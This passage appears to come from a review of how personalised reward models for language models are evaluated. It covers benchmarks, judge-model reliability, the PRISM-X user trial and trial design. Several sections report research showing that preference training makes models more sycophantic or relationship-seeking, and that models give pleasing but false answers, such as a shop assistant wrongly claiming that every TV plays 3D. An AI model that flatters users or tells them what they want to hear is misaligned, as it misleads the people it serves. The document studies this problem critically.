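Rezk and colleagues conclude that developers can't use reward accuracy to choose which personal reward to deploy. Four features of the study limit how widely this conclusion applies.

The reward models were small, and one with half a billion parameters guided a policy 14 times its size. A larger reward model might give more useful scores for unfinished text. The comparison also left out the more accurate recent methods, such as P-GenRM.

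Paper titles are also an unusual test of personalisation. Any reader would reject a title that belongs to another paper, so choosing between the two titles in a pair depends little on personal taste. That may be why the pooled reward picked the right title in 85% of pairs without knowing the author, and why no personal reward did better. Retrieved examples also had an advantage because they came from the same researcher's papers on similar topics. They supplied technical vocabulary as well as style, and matching either one raises the ROUGE-1 score.

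The study used a separate reward only in guided decoding. Reward accuracy may better predict response quality in best-of-N, which scores only finished responses, as most reward models learn to do. Rezk and colleagues argue that scoring unfinished text can't be the whole problem, since GenARM learns to score individual tokens and did no better. But GenARM is a pooled method, so its results can't show how well a personal reward trained the same way would do. P-DPO, which changes the policy's weights, reached a policy accuracy of 78% on Pref-LaMP, but its ROUGE-1 with the smallest policy was 40.7, about the same as without steering.

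Finally, Rezk and colleagues changed some of the methods they tested. They ran PReF on PRISM's real judgements instead of the simulated ones its developers had used, so it lacked the overlap it relies on. They also redesigned PReF's starting procedure so that it could score one response at a time. For one version of LoRe, they left out the pretrained reward model that the original builds on. These changes make the test more realistic for a developer with sparse data but less fair to the methods as designed. They also report that LoRe's published code doesn't reproduce its results on PRISM, because of a problem in preparing the data.

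The safest conclusion is that a more accurate reward doesn't guarantee better responses. The evidence for the stronger claim, that reward accuracy and response quality are unrelated, comes from small reward models, one kind of steering and very noisy rankings.

### A benchmark meant to predict response quality

*Personalized RewardBench* says that accuracy on its benchmark reliably predicts how well a reward model will steer a policy.

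The benchmark has 2,830 preference pairs, one for each user, on arts and entertainment, lifestyle, and society and culture. The questions come from LaMP-QA, a dataset that provides each user's earlier posts and about five criteria for a good answer to their question. Gemini 3 Flash wrote both responses in each pair, with instructions to meet the criteria in the preferred response and avoid them in the rejected one.

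Human annotators gave the preferred responses 4.8 to 4.9 out of 5 for meeting the criteria and the rejected ones less than 1.5. The rejected responses also scored 0.3 to 0.7 points lower for factuality, relevance and helpfulness, although the researchers describe the two groups as equal in general quality. A reward model can therefore get some pairs right just by choosing the generally better answer. Style can also help it choose, since a simple classifier given only the frequency of words such as "the" and "of" picked the preferred response up to 65% of the time.

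The highest accuracy was 75.94%, which Gemini 3 Flash reached on the lifestyle questions. When the researchers gave the same model the user's true criteria, its accuracy rose to between 97.8% and 99.1%. They conclude that reward models struggle with personalisation, but in the main test they gave the models only the question and the responses, with no user profile. The 75.94% therefore shows how far a user's criteria overlap with what people generally want.

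In a separate test, accuracy fell when the researchers added the user's earlier posts to the reward models' input. It recovered, and often exceeded its original level, when a second model first turned the posts into a list of likely criteria. Of the several personal reward models they also fine-tuned, the most accurate was an ordinary Bradley-Terry model with 3 billion parameters, and adding a summary of the user lowered its accuracy by 1 to 3 points. The benchmark has only one question per user, so it can't test methods such as PReF and LoRe, which fit a reward to each user's own past choices.

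To find out whether a reward model's accuracy predicts response quality, the researchers used each of six general-purpose reward models to steer a policy with half a billion parameters. In one test, the reward model picked the best of 16 responses. In the other, the researchers trained the policy with PPO, using the reward model's scores as the reward. A judge model with 32 billion parameters then scored the responses from 0 to 1 against the user's criteria.

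| Reward model | Rank on the benchmark | Rank with best-of-16 | Rank with PPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| InternLM2, 7 billion | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Skywork, 8 billion | 2 | 5 | 4 |
| Skywork, 1 billion | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Skywork, 3 billion | 4 | 4 | 5 |
| InternLM2, 20 billion | 5 | 6 | 6 |
| InternLM2, 1.8 billion | 6 | 2 | 2 |

The benchmark ranked the best reward model first but the second-best one last. Spearman's correlation, which runs from −1 for opposite rankings to 1 for identical ones, was 0.26 for best-of-16 and 0.37 for PPO. Two random rankings of six items would have a correlation of at least 0.26 about 33% of the time and at least 0.37 about 25% of the time. The correlation would have to reach about 0.83 to occur by chance less than 5% of the time.

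The researchers point out that they measured each reward model's accuracy on hundreds of pairs, which makes the benchmark ranking fairly stable. The main weakness remains, because six reward models are too few to support a claim about reward models in general. The benchmark did better than the filtered Arena and PRISM sets that Ryan and colleagues made, whose correlations ranged from 0.03 to 0.14, but six models are also too few to establish that difference.

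None of the six reward models received a user profile in these tests, so the results don't show whether a more accurate personal reward would produce better responses. Even without personalisation, best-of-16 with the best general reward raised the average score from 0.14 to 0.23.

The researchers set PPO's penalty for moving away from the original policy to zero, and the results also show that training without it can lower scores as well as raise them. Training with the 8-billion-parameter Skywork model raised the score on lifestyle questions from 0.15 to 0.36 but lowered it from 0.14 to 0.02 on society and culture. For two of the six reward models, the trained policy was worse on average than the original.

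### How far to trust judge models

*Personalized RewardBench*, like much other research on personalised responses, depends on a judge model. The benchmark's judge preferred the same response as human annotators in 97.5% of pairs, but the researchers had built those pairs so that one response met the user's criteria and the other avoided them. It is much harder to rank two responses from a small policy model that each meet only one criterion in five.

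In *PersonaFeedback*, Tao, Zhu and colleagues (2025) tested how judging gets harder as responses become more alike. They wrote questions for 200 invented personas and had nine people choose the response that suited each persona better. This gave 8,298 pairs in three tiers of difficulty. With the persona in the prompt, leading language models agreed with the human majority on about 90% of easy pairs but only about 65–71% of hard ones. The best general-purpose reward model did about as well on the hard pairs. People also disagreed more on these pairs, so nobody could score close to 100%.

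The easy pairs may test for a preference for wordy responses rather than personal fit. Tao and colleagues had a reward model rate each response for verbosity. On the easy questions about a specific persona, the human majority had chosen the wordier response 84% of the time, so a judge that always picked the wordier response would do well. Tao and colleagues also found that giving models the persona's profile helped considerably, but giving them retrieved fragments of the persona's past reading was usually no better than giving them nothing.

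Language model judges seem less reliable when the users and responses are less artificial. In *Re-Centering Humans in LLM Personalization*, Zhang, Liu and August (2026) took facts about real users from their past chatbot conversations. Five language models answered new prompts with and without the relevant facts, and three annotators compared the two versions. On a scale where 3 means no preference and 5 means a strong preference for the personalised version, the annotators' average rating was 3.18, and they rated 54.6% of the personalised responses no better than the generic ones. The same five models, acting as judges, gave average ratings between 3.41 and 4.02.

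The judges' rankings were closer to the humans' than their average scores were. Their Spearman correlations with the mean human rating ranged from 0.11 for Gemma 4 to 0.38 for Llama 3.3, which also gave the most inflated scores. The annotators' ratings correlated with one another at only 0.33, which implies that a fourth annotator's ratings would correlate with the mean of the other three at about 0.44, so the best judges were not far behind a person. Reward models that the team trained on the human ratings reached a correlation of about 0.3.

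Inflated scores do the most harm when a developer compares personalised responses with generic ones, a comparison that almost every study of personalisation makes. One cause is that some judges reward a response for mentioning the user. An opening such as "Given your interest in machine learning" makes an answer look personalised even if the rest would be the same for anyone. Several open-weight judges gave such responses higher scores, while the human annotators hardly cared. Claude Sonnet 4.6 marked them down by 0.39 points. The models that mentioned users most often in their own answers also tended to reward such mentions most as judges, which is a good reason not to let a model judge its own responses.

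The annotators in that study were strangers to the users. *PERSONAJUDGE* (He, Qi and colleagues, 2026) tested whether a judge model can predict one person's verdict, using 4,200 judgements from 32 trained annotators, who could prefer either response or neither. Judge models with no information about the annotator were right 45% of the time on harmlessness and 50% on helpfulness, where random guessing would give 33%. Adding examples of the annotator's past judgements raised accuracy by only 1 to 3 points on average. The paper's recommended configuration, with eight examples and the annotator's spoken reasons for each, reached 58% on harmlessness and 56% on helpfulness.

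As a control, they also gave the judge another annotator's examples. Judges did better with the right person's examples, by 3 points on harmlessness and 4 on helpfulness, so they had learned something about individuals. On average, though, the judges did not reliably beat a rule that always predicts each annotator's most common answer. They were also least accurate for people who often disagreed with the majority. A pooled reward serves these people worst, so a test of personalisation most needs accurate judgements for them. An earlier study, *Can LLM be a Personalized Judge?* (Dong, Hu and Collier, 2024), also found that judges given a short persona often disagreed with the real person's choices.

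An overall result can also look clear when the two judges behind it disagree on nearly half of the items. In *Privacy Personalization Trade offs in LLMs* (2026), Gemini and an OpenAI model each compared machine-written text with the user's own. The machine-written text won 49.7% of the time, which seems to show that the two are equally good. But the judges agreed on only 53% of the 249 items, barely more than the 50% expected if both had chosen at random.

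Small changes to the judge's instructions can also affect the results. *The Missing Coefficients* (2026) shows each pair to the judge in both orders and discards the pair if the preference changes. Most conclusions held when the researchers reworded the personas. But for one persona and task, rewording raised the share of pairs with inconsistent verdicts from 49% to 73%, so the win rate was based on about a quarter of the comparisons.

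The best result for judge models comes from *Behaviorally Grounded User Profiles from the Wild for Personalized Alignment* (2026). Nine graduate students read the same user profiles as the judge and chose the more personalised and useful response from each pair, making 419 judgements in total. The judge agreed with their majority verdict 90% of the time. This is good evidence that a judge can apply a written profile much as other readers would, but it doesn't show which responses the users themselves would prefer, since they might not want what their profiles suggest.

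### A minimum automatic test

A developer can avoid the worst of these problems with a fairly small set of checks:

1. Set aside some users entirely, and tune the strength of steering on the others. Tune the pooled and personal rewards with equal care, because a badly tuned baseline makes any rival look good.
2. Generate responses to the same prompts in five ways: without steering, with the pooled reward, with the user's personal reward, with another user's personal reward, and with the user's information in the prompt. The policy and sampling settings should be the same throughout. The other user's reward shows whether any gain is really personal.
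3. Report reward accuracy and policy accuracy on all the held-back pairs. They help to locate a failure. If reward accuracy is high and policy accuracy is low, the problem lies in the steering.
4. Grade the generated responses with something that played no part in steering them. Where users have written comparable texts, measure similarity to those. Otherwise, use a judge from a different model family, and give it criteria that the reward model never saw.
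5. Show the judge each pair in both orders, repeat a sample with reworded criteria, and report how many pairs have no consistent winner. Report the length of the responses and how often they mention the user, too.
6. Test the judge on choices that these users have already made. It should beat both a rule that predicts each user's most common answer and the same judge with another user's criteria.

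An unreliable judge also requires more comparisons. Suppose users prefer the personal reward's responses to the pooled reward's 60% of the time, and the judge agrees with the user on 70% of pairs, with random errors. The judge will then favour the personal reward in 0.6 × 0.7 + 0.4 × 0.3 = 54% of comparisons. Detecting that difference reliably takes about 1,200 independent comparisons, against about 200 with a perfect judge. More comparisons reduce random error but can't remove a bias towards, say, longer answers. The developer can detect such a bias only by comparing the judge's verdicts with the users' own.

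## Testing the responses on real users

Only a few studies have asked people to judge responses tailored to them, and most compared those responses only with a generic model's. PRISM-X is the one large trial that also compared them with responses from a model based on data pooled across users.

### Beating a default answer

Shenfeld and colleagues tested PReF, their weighted-sum method, on 28 volunteers. Each volunteer chose between two answers to each of 30 prompts. PReF used the first 15 choices to fit the volunteer's weights. For the last 15 prompts, volunteers chose between GPT-4o's default answer and a personalised revision of it. They didn't know that the two halves had different purposes.

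The researchers couldn't change GPT-4o's weights, so they generated many revisions of its default answer and used PReF to pick the one with the highest reward for each volunteer. Each revision was written to show two random traits, such as "concise" and "humorous". The volunteers preferred the personalised answer 67% of the time, counting "neither" as a tie (95% confidence interval: 57% to 77%).

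The study compared PReF only with GPT-4o's default responses, so it can't show that personalisation caused the gain. The possible traits included polite and rude, confident and uncertain, and engaging and unengaging. Most people probably have the same preferences on several of these, and a pooled reward choosing from the same revisions would also have avoided the rude ones. If the pooled reward had beaten the default 63% of the time, for example, the personal weights would have added only 4 percentage points. The volunteers were also all graduate students or postdoctoral researchers at Harvard and MIT, mostly in science and engineering, so some of what PReF learned may have been that group's shared taste. Shenfeld and colleagues did compare PReF with a pooled reward on simulated users, and PReF's win rate was about 10% higher in one test and more than 25% higher in another.

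The benefit seems to have varied a lot between participants. The confidence interval is about twice as wide as 420 unrelated choices would give, and a histogram of 25 participants' results shows that some preferred the personalised answer almost every time while others were nearly indifferent. Shenfeld and colleagues suggest that their small set of traits offered some people nothing better than the default. Part of the spread is chance, since someone who truly preferred the personalised answer 67% of the time would still have about an 8% chance of picking it in fewer than half of 15 comparisons.

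An improvement that most users would like can easily be mistaken for personalisation. *After Talking with 1,000 Personas* (Xuan, Wu and colleagues, 2026) tested an assistant that offers help without being asked. In the test, 34 people saw storyboards of everyday situations, each with one response from a personalised assistant and one from a non-personalised version. They preferred the personalised response in 62% of comparisons. But the assistant had adapted to invented personas and had no information about the participants. When participants explained their choices, they often mentioned things that many people would like, such as good timing and asking before acting. A system can therefore win 62% of comparisons with a generic one without being adapted to the people judging it, and 62% is well within PReF's confidence interval.

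### The PRISM-X trial

For PRISM-X, Kirk and colleagues went back to the people who had rated chatbots for PRISM in 2023. About two years later, 530 of them, born in 52 countries, tested four models:

- **Base:** Llama 3.1 with 8 billion parameters, as Meta released it.
- **Pooled fine-tuning:** the same model after DPO training on all of the PRISM ratings together.
- **Personalised fine-tuning:** the same model after P-DPO training on those ratings, with a separate set of learned numbers for each participant.
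- **Prompting:** a Llama model with a description of the participant in its system prompt.

PRISM-X tests whether training on personal preferences helps. It tests only indirectly whether a personalised reward model would help, because P-DPO has no separate reward model. A great advantage of PRISM-X is that its participants were the same people whose ratings had trained the personalised model.

Each participant held four rounds of conversation: one on any subject, one on their values, one on something controversial and one on their emotional wellbeing. PRISM had not included the wellbeing round. In each round, the participant wrote an opening prompt, saw all four models' responses side by side under labels such as "Model A", and picked a favourite. They then talked to all four models for at least two minutes, ranked them, rated them from 0 to 100, and said how much they would pay for a weekly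 subscription, up to $10. The labels and positions changed each round, so participants could not track a model between rounds.

| | Personalised fine-tuning | Pooled fine-tuning | Base | Prompting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chosen as best first response | 31.8% | 28.5% | 22.0% | 17.7% |
| Odds of ranking first after the conversation, relative to base | 1.70 | 1.60 | 1 | 0.80 |
| Rating, in points relative to base | +5.78 | +4.33 | 0 | −3.61 |
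| How engaging it was, relative to base | +7.69 | +5.93 | 0 | −4.50 |
| How personalised it felt, relative to base | +6.99 | +5.54 | 0 | −3.88 |
| Weekly payment, relative to base | +$0.43 | +$0.33 | $0 | −$0.22 |

The approaches rank in the same order on every measure. Both fine-tuned models did clearly better than the base model, including in conversations about wellbeing, while prompting did clearly worse than the base model. The average bid was $2.96, but the payments were hypothetical because no subscription was available.

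The personalised model's lead over the pooled one is much smaller. Among people who chose one of the two as the best first response, 53% chose the personalised one. After the conversations, it would win an estimated 51% of comparisons with the pooled model, with an interval of 49% to 53%. Its rating was 1.46 points higher, about a quarter of its gain over the base model. This difference was statistically significant. The differences in first choices and payments just missed significance after correction for multiple tests, and the difference in final rankings was not close to significant.

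Even the personalised model's 1.46-point lead over the pooled model may be an overestimate. About 7% of conversations contained a technical error, most often because no processor was available, and the pooled model had more errors than the others. An error on the first turn lowered a model's score by about 56 points, so the size of the lead depends heavily on how errors are handled. The lead is 4 points with no adjustment and 1.46 in Kirk and colleagues' main analysis, which adjusts for errors statistically. It fell to 0.7 points, or 11% of the gain over the base model, when they dropped every round that contained an error, and to 0.4 when they dropped every participant who had met one. These last two comparisons use less data, but everyone in them saw four working models. By contrast, the personalised model's lead in first choices hardly changed when they dropped the rounds with errors.

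The pooled and personalised models also came from separate training runs with different loss functions, so one could have turned out slightly better for reasons unrelated to the participants. Comparing the P-DPO model's responses using a participant's own learned numbers with its responses using the generic numbers would have avoided this problem.

PRISM-X may also understate the benefit of personal training. The typical participant had supplied only 19 comparisons, two years earlier. The pooled model may have adapted to participants through their prompts, especially if they returned to the same topics in the same style. The gain from personal training was small on this data, but it could be larger for users with hundreds of recent judgements.

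Participants were poor at telling whether a model had adapted to them. They rated the pooled model 5.5 points higher than the base model for how likely it was to know their preferences, although it had no information about who was asking. When they picked the most personalised of the first responses, they picked their favourite 79% of the time. A survey that asks users whether responses feel personal will therefore mostly measure whether users like the responses.

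Participants' behaviour gave a weaker signal than their stated preferences. They were slightly more likely to address the personalised model first, and wrote 13 more characters per conversation to it than to the base model. But the model that ranked highest on a behavioural measure matched the participant's stated favourite only 30–39% of the time, compared with 25% by chance.

These averages don't show how the gain varied between participants. The main regressions account for some people rating every model more generously than others do, but they estimate a single effect of each model for everybody. An average gain of 1.5 points could mean that everyone gained 1.5 points, or that a tenth of participants gained 15 points and the rest gained nothing. In the second case, personalisation would be well worth having for that tenth.

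### Longer and more flattering responses

Some of the fine-tuned models' advantage comes from length. Their first responses averaged 355 characters, compared with 306 for the base model and 262 for the prompted models. Each extra 100 characters multiplied the odds that a participant chose a response by 1.57. At that rate, length alone would multiply the odds, relative to the base model, by about 1.25 for the fine-tuned models and 0.82 for the prompted models. The actual figures were 1.46 for the personalised model, 1.31 for the pooled model and 0.80 for the prompted models. By this rough calculation, length accounts for nearly all of the prompted models' loss, most of the pooled model's gain and about half of the personalised model's gain.

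Kirk and colleagues added length to their regressions and reached a similar conclusion, that personalisation has benefits beyond longer text. The personalised model kept a significant advantage over the base model, while the pooled model's advantage shrank more. Their conclusion is plausible, but the evidence is indirect because the comparison is with the base model. Adjusting for length can also hide a real gain from personalisation. If a model learns that one user likes long answers and another likes short ones, the change in length is itself the benefit to each user.

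Kirk and colleagues then had GPT-5.4 score every model's responses from 1 to 10 on four traits. The table compares the two fine-tuned models with the other two, and shows how strongly each trait predicted ratings with length and the other traits held constant.

| | Change with fine-tuning | Rating points per point of the trait |
|---|---|---|
| Specificity (concrete content that fits the question) | +0.46 | 4.88 |
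| Sycophancy | +0.50 | 2.25 |
| Relationship-seeking (acting as a friend, claiming shared experiences) | +0.63 | 1.11 |
| Opinionatedness | −0.11 | no clear link |

Multiplying the two columns gives a rough estimate of each trait's contribution: 2.2 points for specificity, 1.1 for sycophancy and 0.7 for relationship-seeking. People seem to have rewarded useful detail most, but part of the measured improvement came with traits that could be bad for them. Fine-tuning raised these traits because people had given higher ratings in 2023 to responses that showed them. The figures combine the pooled and personalised models, so they don't show whether fitting a model to one person makes it more sycophantic than fitting it to everyone. They also depend on how GPT-5.4 scored sycophancy. Its scores were consistent when it graded the same conversations again, but they could still be wrong.

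### Why prompting lost here but won elsewhere

Prompting came last in PRISM-X, but in Rezk and colleagues' test on paper titles, the two larger policies did better with examples in the prompt than with any reward. These results are compatible because the studies gave the model different information and compared prompting with different methods.

Some prompts in PRISM-X gave only demographic facts about the participant, such as age, gender and employment. Others added a profile that GPT-4o had written from the participant's stated preferences, past conversations and ratings. Rezk and colleagues instead supplied the user's past choices, and got the best results with choices about similar papers. A profile might include the fact that someone values clarity, but an old title gives the policy an example of what that person's titles look like. In Xuan and colleagues' simulations, however, adding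 the five most relevant recent interactions to the prompt made the responses worse.

The two experiments also compared prompting with very different methods. In Rezk and colleagues' experiment, it was compared with reward-guided decoding, which barely improved on the unsteered policy. In PRISM-X, it was compared with models that had learned what users generally like from the ratings of PRISM's 1,500 participants, while the prompted models had no training on those ratings. The fair test would have put the profile in the prompt of the model fine-tuned on the pooled ratings. Without that test, the result shows that pooled preference training helped more than a profile did, but leaves open whether P-DPO is a better way to use information about a person.

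The results also depend on the task. The retrieved titles supplied words that raised the ROUGE-1 score. Matching words doesn't earn a higher score in the same way in a conversation about someone's values, where participants rated responses by their own preferences. They tended to prefer longer responses, and the prompted models wrote the shortest ones.

The paper's results for the prompted models also seem to conflict. Kirk and colleagues randomly gave each participant one of four versions, with either 8 or 70 billion parameters and either the short or the fuller description. A footnote reports average ratings of 59 for the fuller description and 52 for demographics alone, which suggests that better information helped a lot. But in the appendix's regression, the two descriptions differ by less than 1 point, and the larger model scores 6 points lower than the smaller one. The analysis of first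 choices also suggests that model size mattered. If the appendix is right, adding a description hardly changed the ratings of the 8-billion-parameter model, and most of prompting's deficit came from the larger model. That would be surprising, since larger models usually write better answers, and it makes the result weak evidence about prompting in general.

Kirk and colleagues limit the finding to small open-weight models with unoptimised prompts, and expect prompting to work better with the strongest models. Commercial assistants use those models, often with much richer user histories.

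The results for prompts were different with simulated users. Shenfeld and colleagues used the instructions that PRISM participants had written for an ideal AI model as system prompts. GPT-4o, simulating the participants, chose the resulting responses over generic ones 62% of the time, compared with 77% for PReF with five judgements and 80% with ten. The simulated participants' profiles included those same instructions, which gave the prompted responses an advantage they wouldn't have with real people.

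Users may accept some methods of personalisation more readily than others, regardless of which works best. Kirk and colleagues asked participants how useful and comfortable they would find six sources of information for personalisation, and how much control each would leave them. On a scale of 0 to 100, written instructions averaged 76 and ratings of responses 73. Full chat history, which many memory features draw on, averaged 64, demographics 61 and psychological traits 50. A camera that tracks facial expressions or eye movements came last, at 36. Personal reward models usually learn from ratings or choices, one of the two sources that participants scored highest.

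### Can simulated users replace the trial?

PRISM-X took 530 people an average of 52 minutes each. Kirk and colleagues tested whether simulated participants would have given the same results by having GPT-4o play each person, using that person's demographics, values and instructions for an ideal model. In one version, GPT-4o read the participant's real conversations and ranked the four models. In the other, it held its own conversations before ranking the models.

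| | Average Kendall's τ with the person's ranking | Share of favourites matched |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o ranking the real conversations | 0.22 | 40% |
| GPT-4o holding its own conversations | 0.11 | 32% |
| The person's own ratings | 0.57 | 69% |
| Random ranking | 0 | 25% |

A τ of 0.22 means that GPT-4o and the person ranked 61% of pairs of models in the same order, and a τ of 0.11 means 56%. People's own ratings agreed with their rankings on 79% of pairs. Simulated users are therefore poor substitutes for particular people, even when they are given a profile that the person wrote.

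They did much better on averages. In both versions, the overall strength of the four models correlated with the human results at 0.98 or higher. But this is an easy test, because there were only four models and the two fine-tuned ones were well ahead. The two versions ranked those fine-tuned models differently, and that comparison matters most for personalisation. GPT-4o put the personalised model first after its own conversations but the pooled model first when it read the real ones.

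Some of the errors came from the order of presentation. When GPT-4o held its own conversations, it ranked the first model in its input best 45% of the time and the last one 7%. People ranked the model in each of the four screen positions best between 23% and 29% of the time. Kirk and colleagues randomised the order, so this bias cancelled out in the averages, but it still distorted many individual rankings.

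The simulated conversations were also unlike real ones. GPT-4o tended to bring up safe policy topics such as remote work, while people also raised abortion, immigration and recent news. GPT-4o's messages were long and polished, and it praised the models far more than people did, scoring 3.4 out of 10 for sycophancy against their 1.2. The models in turn were more sycophantic, more specific and much more opinionated with GPT-4o than with people.

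In conversations with people, a more sycophantic message from either side tended to make the other side's next message more sycophantic, but with simulated users, the models became less sycophantic after a flattering message. A test with simulated users could therefore miss how flattery builds up in real use.

Results can also depend on which model simulates the user. Xuan and colleagues tested one assistant with three simulators. Its average quality score, on a scale from 0 to 1, was 0.92 with GPT-4.1, 0.95 with Llama 3.1 and 0.62 with Claude Sonnet 4. Those gaps are far larger than the difference between the pooled and personalised models in PRISM-X. More advanced simulators may do better than GPT-4o did, but a developer would need human judgements to find out.

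### Trials with repeated use

An assistant that learns from its user might become more valuable over time, which a single session can't show. Xuan and colleagues tried to test this in a small study. They split 34 participants among an assistant that adapted after each of ten interactions, one that kept the average preferences of a simulated population, and one that alternated between the two. The second assistant is a pooled comparator, so the design can test whether adapting to the individual improves on using average preferences. The method adds a learned adjustment to the model's internal activations and doesn't use a reward model.

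The adaptive assistant had higher average scores for trust, comfort, satisfaction and perceived improvement. But each group had only about 11 people, and Xuan and colleagues treat the result as descriptive. Participants could also see whether the assistant followed their comments. Several people in the fixed group noticed that their ratings seemed to have no effect, which could lower satisfaction even if the responses were equally good.

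*Tailored to you* (2026), a much larger study, shows why a trial over several days needs a comparison group. Researchers at Google DeepMind had 992 people ask language models for advice every day for five days. Some used a model that remembered earlier conversations, some used one that had their answers to a survey, and the rest used a model with no personalisation. Several of the changes over the five days came mainly from repeated use rather than personalisation. If the researchers had followed only the personalised groups, they could have credited personalisation with changes that happened in every group. Personalisation did affect people's attitudes and behaviour around seeking advice and sharing information. The study can't show what a personal reward would add, because neither personalised model used one and both were compared with a model that had no personalisation.

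### A trial that isolates the personal part

A better trial would compare similar kinds of response to those in the automatic test described earlier, but with users as the judges. Participants would first supply the judgements needed to fit their personal reward models. A few days later, they would write new prompts and compare pairs of responses without knowing how the researchers had produced each response.

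| Comparison | What a win for the first would show |
|---|---|
| Pooled reward against no steering | Learning what most people like improves the responses |
| Own reward against pooled reward | Knowing this user improves them further |
| Own reward against another participant's reward | The reward has learned something specific to this user |
| Own reward against pooled reward with the user's information in the prompt | A personal reward is worth more than telling the policy about the user |

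The second comparison measures the personal gain, and the third helps to explain it. In the third, each reward serves once as a participant's own and once as a stranger's, so any preference that all the personal rewards share, such as for longer or more flattering responses, cancels out. A preference for length that differs between users doesn't cancel out, nor should it, because the rewards are meant to learn such differences. But beating a stranger's reward isn't enough to justify personalisation, because a stranger's reward may be worse than the pooled one.

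A trial of best-of-N should also include a randomly chosen candidate. *Inference-Time Personalized Alignment with a Few User Preference Queries* (2025) used this control in a blinded test with 960 people on Amazon Mechanical Turk. Its method asks the user a few questions, then selects from a fixed pool of responses or images. Participants compared the policy's most predictable response with the method's choice and with a random one. The random choice shows how much of any difference comes from sampling a more varied response rather than from the method's selection. However, half of the participants played an assigned persona, so their choices can't show whether the method suits people's own tastes.

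The trial would have to be large. If users prefer responses produced using their own reward model to those produced using the pooled one 55% of the time, detecting this with 80% power takes about 800 independent comparisons. Detecting a 53% preference takes about 2,200, and detecting a 51% preference, which is what PRISM-X estimated, takes nearly 20,000. A developer might reasonably decide that a 51% preference isn't worth detecting and plan a trial large enough to detect 53%.

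Several choices from one person provide less information than the same number from different people, because some people benefit more than others. Suppose 300 participants make 12 comparisons each, and their true preference rates have a standard deviation of 11 percentage points. Their 3,600 choices then provide as much information as about 2,300 independent ones, which is just enough. If the standard deviation is 23 points, roughly what PReF's confidence interval implies, the same choices are equivalent to only about 1,100 independent ones. Recruiting more people would help more than asking each person for more comparisons.

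Twelve comparisons are too few to measure one person's gain, since the standard error would be about 14 points. But across 300 people, the researchers can estimate how much the true gains vary by taking the observed variation and subtracting what chance alone would produce. If the gains vary widely, a second session with new prompts would show whether the people who gained most the first time gain again. If they do, a developer could turn personalisation on for them and keep the pooled reward for everyone else.

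## Checking what the user may lose

Even a large blinded trial shows only which responses users prefer. People usually judge a response before they have checked it or acted on it, so they can prefer one that is pleasant but wrong. *RLHS* (2025) gives an example from a simulated online shop. A customer wants the cheapest of three televisions that can play 3D movies. A model trained on immediate feedback responds that all three can and that option C is the cheapest, so the customer chooses C. A model trained on feedback that partly accounted for the outcome responds, correctly, that the shop doesn't specify whether C can play 3D movies, and it recommends B.

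Real users sometimes change their minds too. In *Stayin' Aligned Over Time*, Gebreegziabher, Chen and colleagues (2026) built a browser extension that asks people to rate a chatbot conversation straight away and again after a related event, such as a booking confirmation. Over two weeks, eight participants rated 182 conversations and gave second ratings for 71. Trust changed by the second rating, mostly downwards (p = 0.045). Participants said this was because they had checked other sources or reconsidered their options. This is weak evidence, because the sample was tiny and trust was only one of six qualities they rated.

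The gap between pleasing users and helping them is probably widest in personal advice. Anderson, Kumar and colleagues (2026) argue in *Position* that people trust mentors and therapists for their willingness to say unwelcome things, and that training on immediate preferences makes a chatbot less likely to say them.

### How a personal reward can reinforce a mistake

Suppose ten users ask about a popular myth, and the policy can either repeat the myth or correct it. Nine users prefer the correction 80% of the time. The tenth believes the myth and prefers the response that repeats it 80% of the time. In the pooled judgements, the myth wins 26% of comparisons, so a pooled reward scores it 1.05 lower than the correction. The tenth user's personal reward scores it 1.39 higher. If the unsteered policy repeats the myth 20% of the time, steering changes that figure as follows:

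| Chance that the tenth user gets the myth | β = 1 | β = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Pooled reward | 8% | 3% |
| Personal reward | 50% | 80% |

With pooling, the other nine users' judgements outweigh the tenth user's mistake. The personal reward has nothing to offset it.

Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, prove a general rule for such changes. Let p be the probability that the original policy agrees with a user's false claim. Then steering changes that probability by

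p(1 − p)(m₁ − m₀) / Z,

where m₁ is the average of e^(r/β) over the responses that agree, m₀ is the average over those that correct the user, and Z is the average over all responses. For the tenth user with β at 1, m₁ is 4, m₀ is 1 and Z is 1.6, so the change is 0.16 × 3 / 1.6 = 0.30, which takes the probability from 20% to 50%. If the original policy always corrects the claim, p is 0 and the reward has nothing to amplify. Best-of-N follows a similar rule.

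Shapira and colleagues also show how the reward depends on people's choices. If the Bradley-Terry model fits those choices, the reward favours agreement on average exactly when the average log-odds of choosing an agreeing response over a correcting one is positive. A few strong preferences can therefore outweigh many weak ones. For example, if someone chooses agreement 55% of the time in each of nine pairs but correction 95% of the time in a tenth pair, the reward favours correction on average.

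Shapira and colleagues tested how common the problem is, using factual questions in which the user suggests a wrong answer. For each question, they had a language model write 64 responses that agreed with the user and 64 that corrected the user, then scored them with public reward models. The agreeing responses had the higher average score on 30–40% of the questions. As N grew, best-of-N made the policy agree more often on those questions and less often on the others.

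These were ordinary reward models with no information about individual users, so pooling doesn't remove the problem. If most people like responses that agree with them, a pooled reward will learn to favour agreement with whoever is asking. In PRISM-X, too, fine-tuning made the models more sycophantic.

Shapira and colleagues conjecture, but did not test, that the bias is strongest when the person who wrote the prompt also judges the responses, because that person may share the misconception in the prompt. This is another reason to expect trouble from a personal reward fitted to someone's own conversations, since the same person always does both. The conjecture also applies to pooled rewards trained on datasets such as PRISM, whose participants judged responses to their own prompts.

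### Users who want to be corrected

A personal reward can also make a policy less sycophantic. Suppose instead that nine users prefer agreement 60% of the time, while the tenth wants to know about mistakes and chooses the correction 90% of the time. With β at 1, a policy trained on the pooled reward would give the tenth user the myth 23% of the time, while one trained on that user's personal reward would do so 3% of the time.

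This works only if people choose the responses they would want on reflection. Someone may sincerely ask for blunt criticism of a short story and still pick the kinder review. *The Burden of Interactive Alignment with Inconsistent Preferences* (Shirali, 2025) models a related conflict. Users decide deliberately whether to engage with an item, but impulse determines how long they stay, and an algorithm selects items to maximise their total time. If tempting items hold a user for ten minutes and worthwhile ones for four, offering the worthwhile ones yields more total time only if the user refuses the tempting ones more than 60% of the time.

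Refusing means giving up some enjoyment now for better recommendations later. Shirali proves that only users who look far enough ahead will find this worthwhile, and that the algorithm steers everyone else towards its own objective. A signal that takes a little effort, such as an extra click to show disinterest, makes it much easier for users to get what they want. Shirali models engagement rather than preference pairs, but the user of a personal reward similarly has to choose unwelcome responses consistently enough for the reward to learn from them.

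### The personalisation tax

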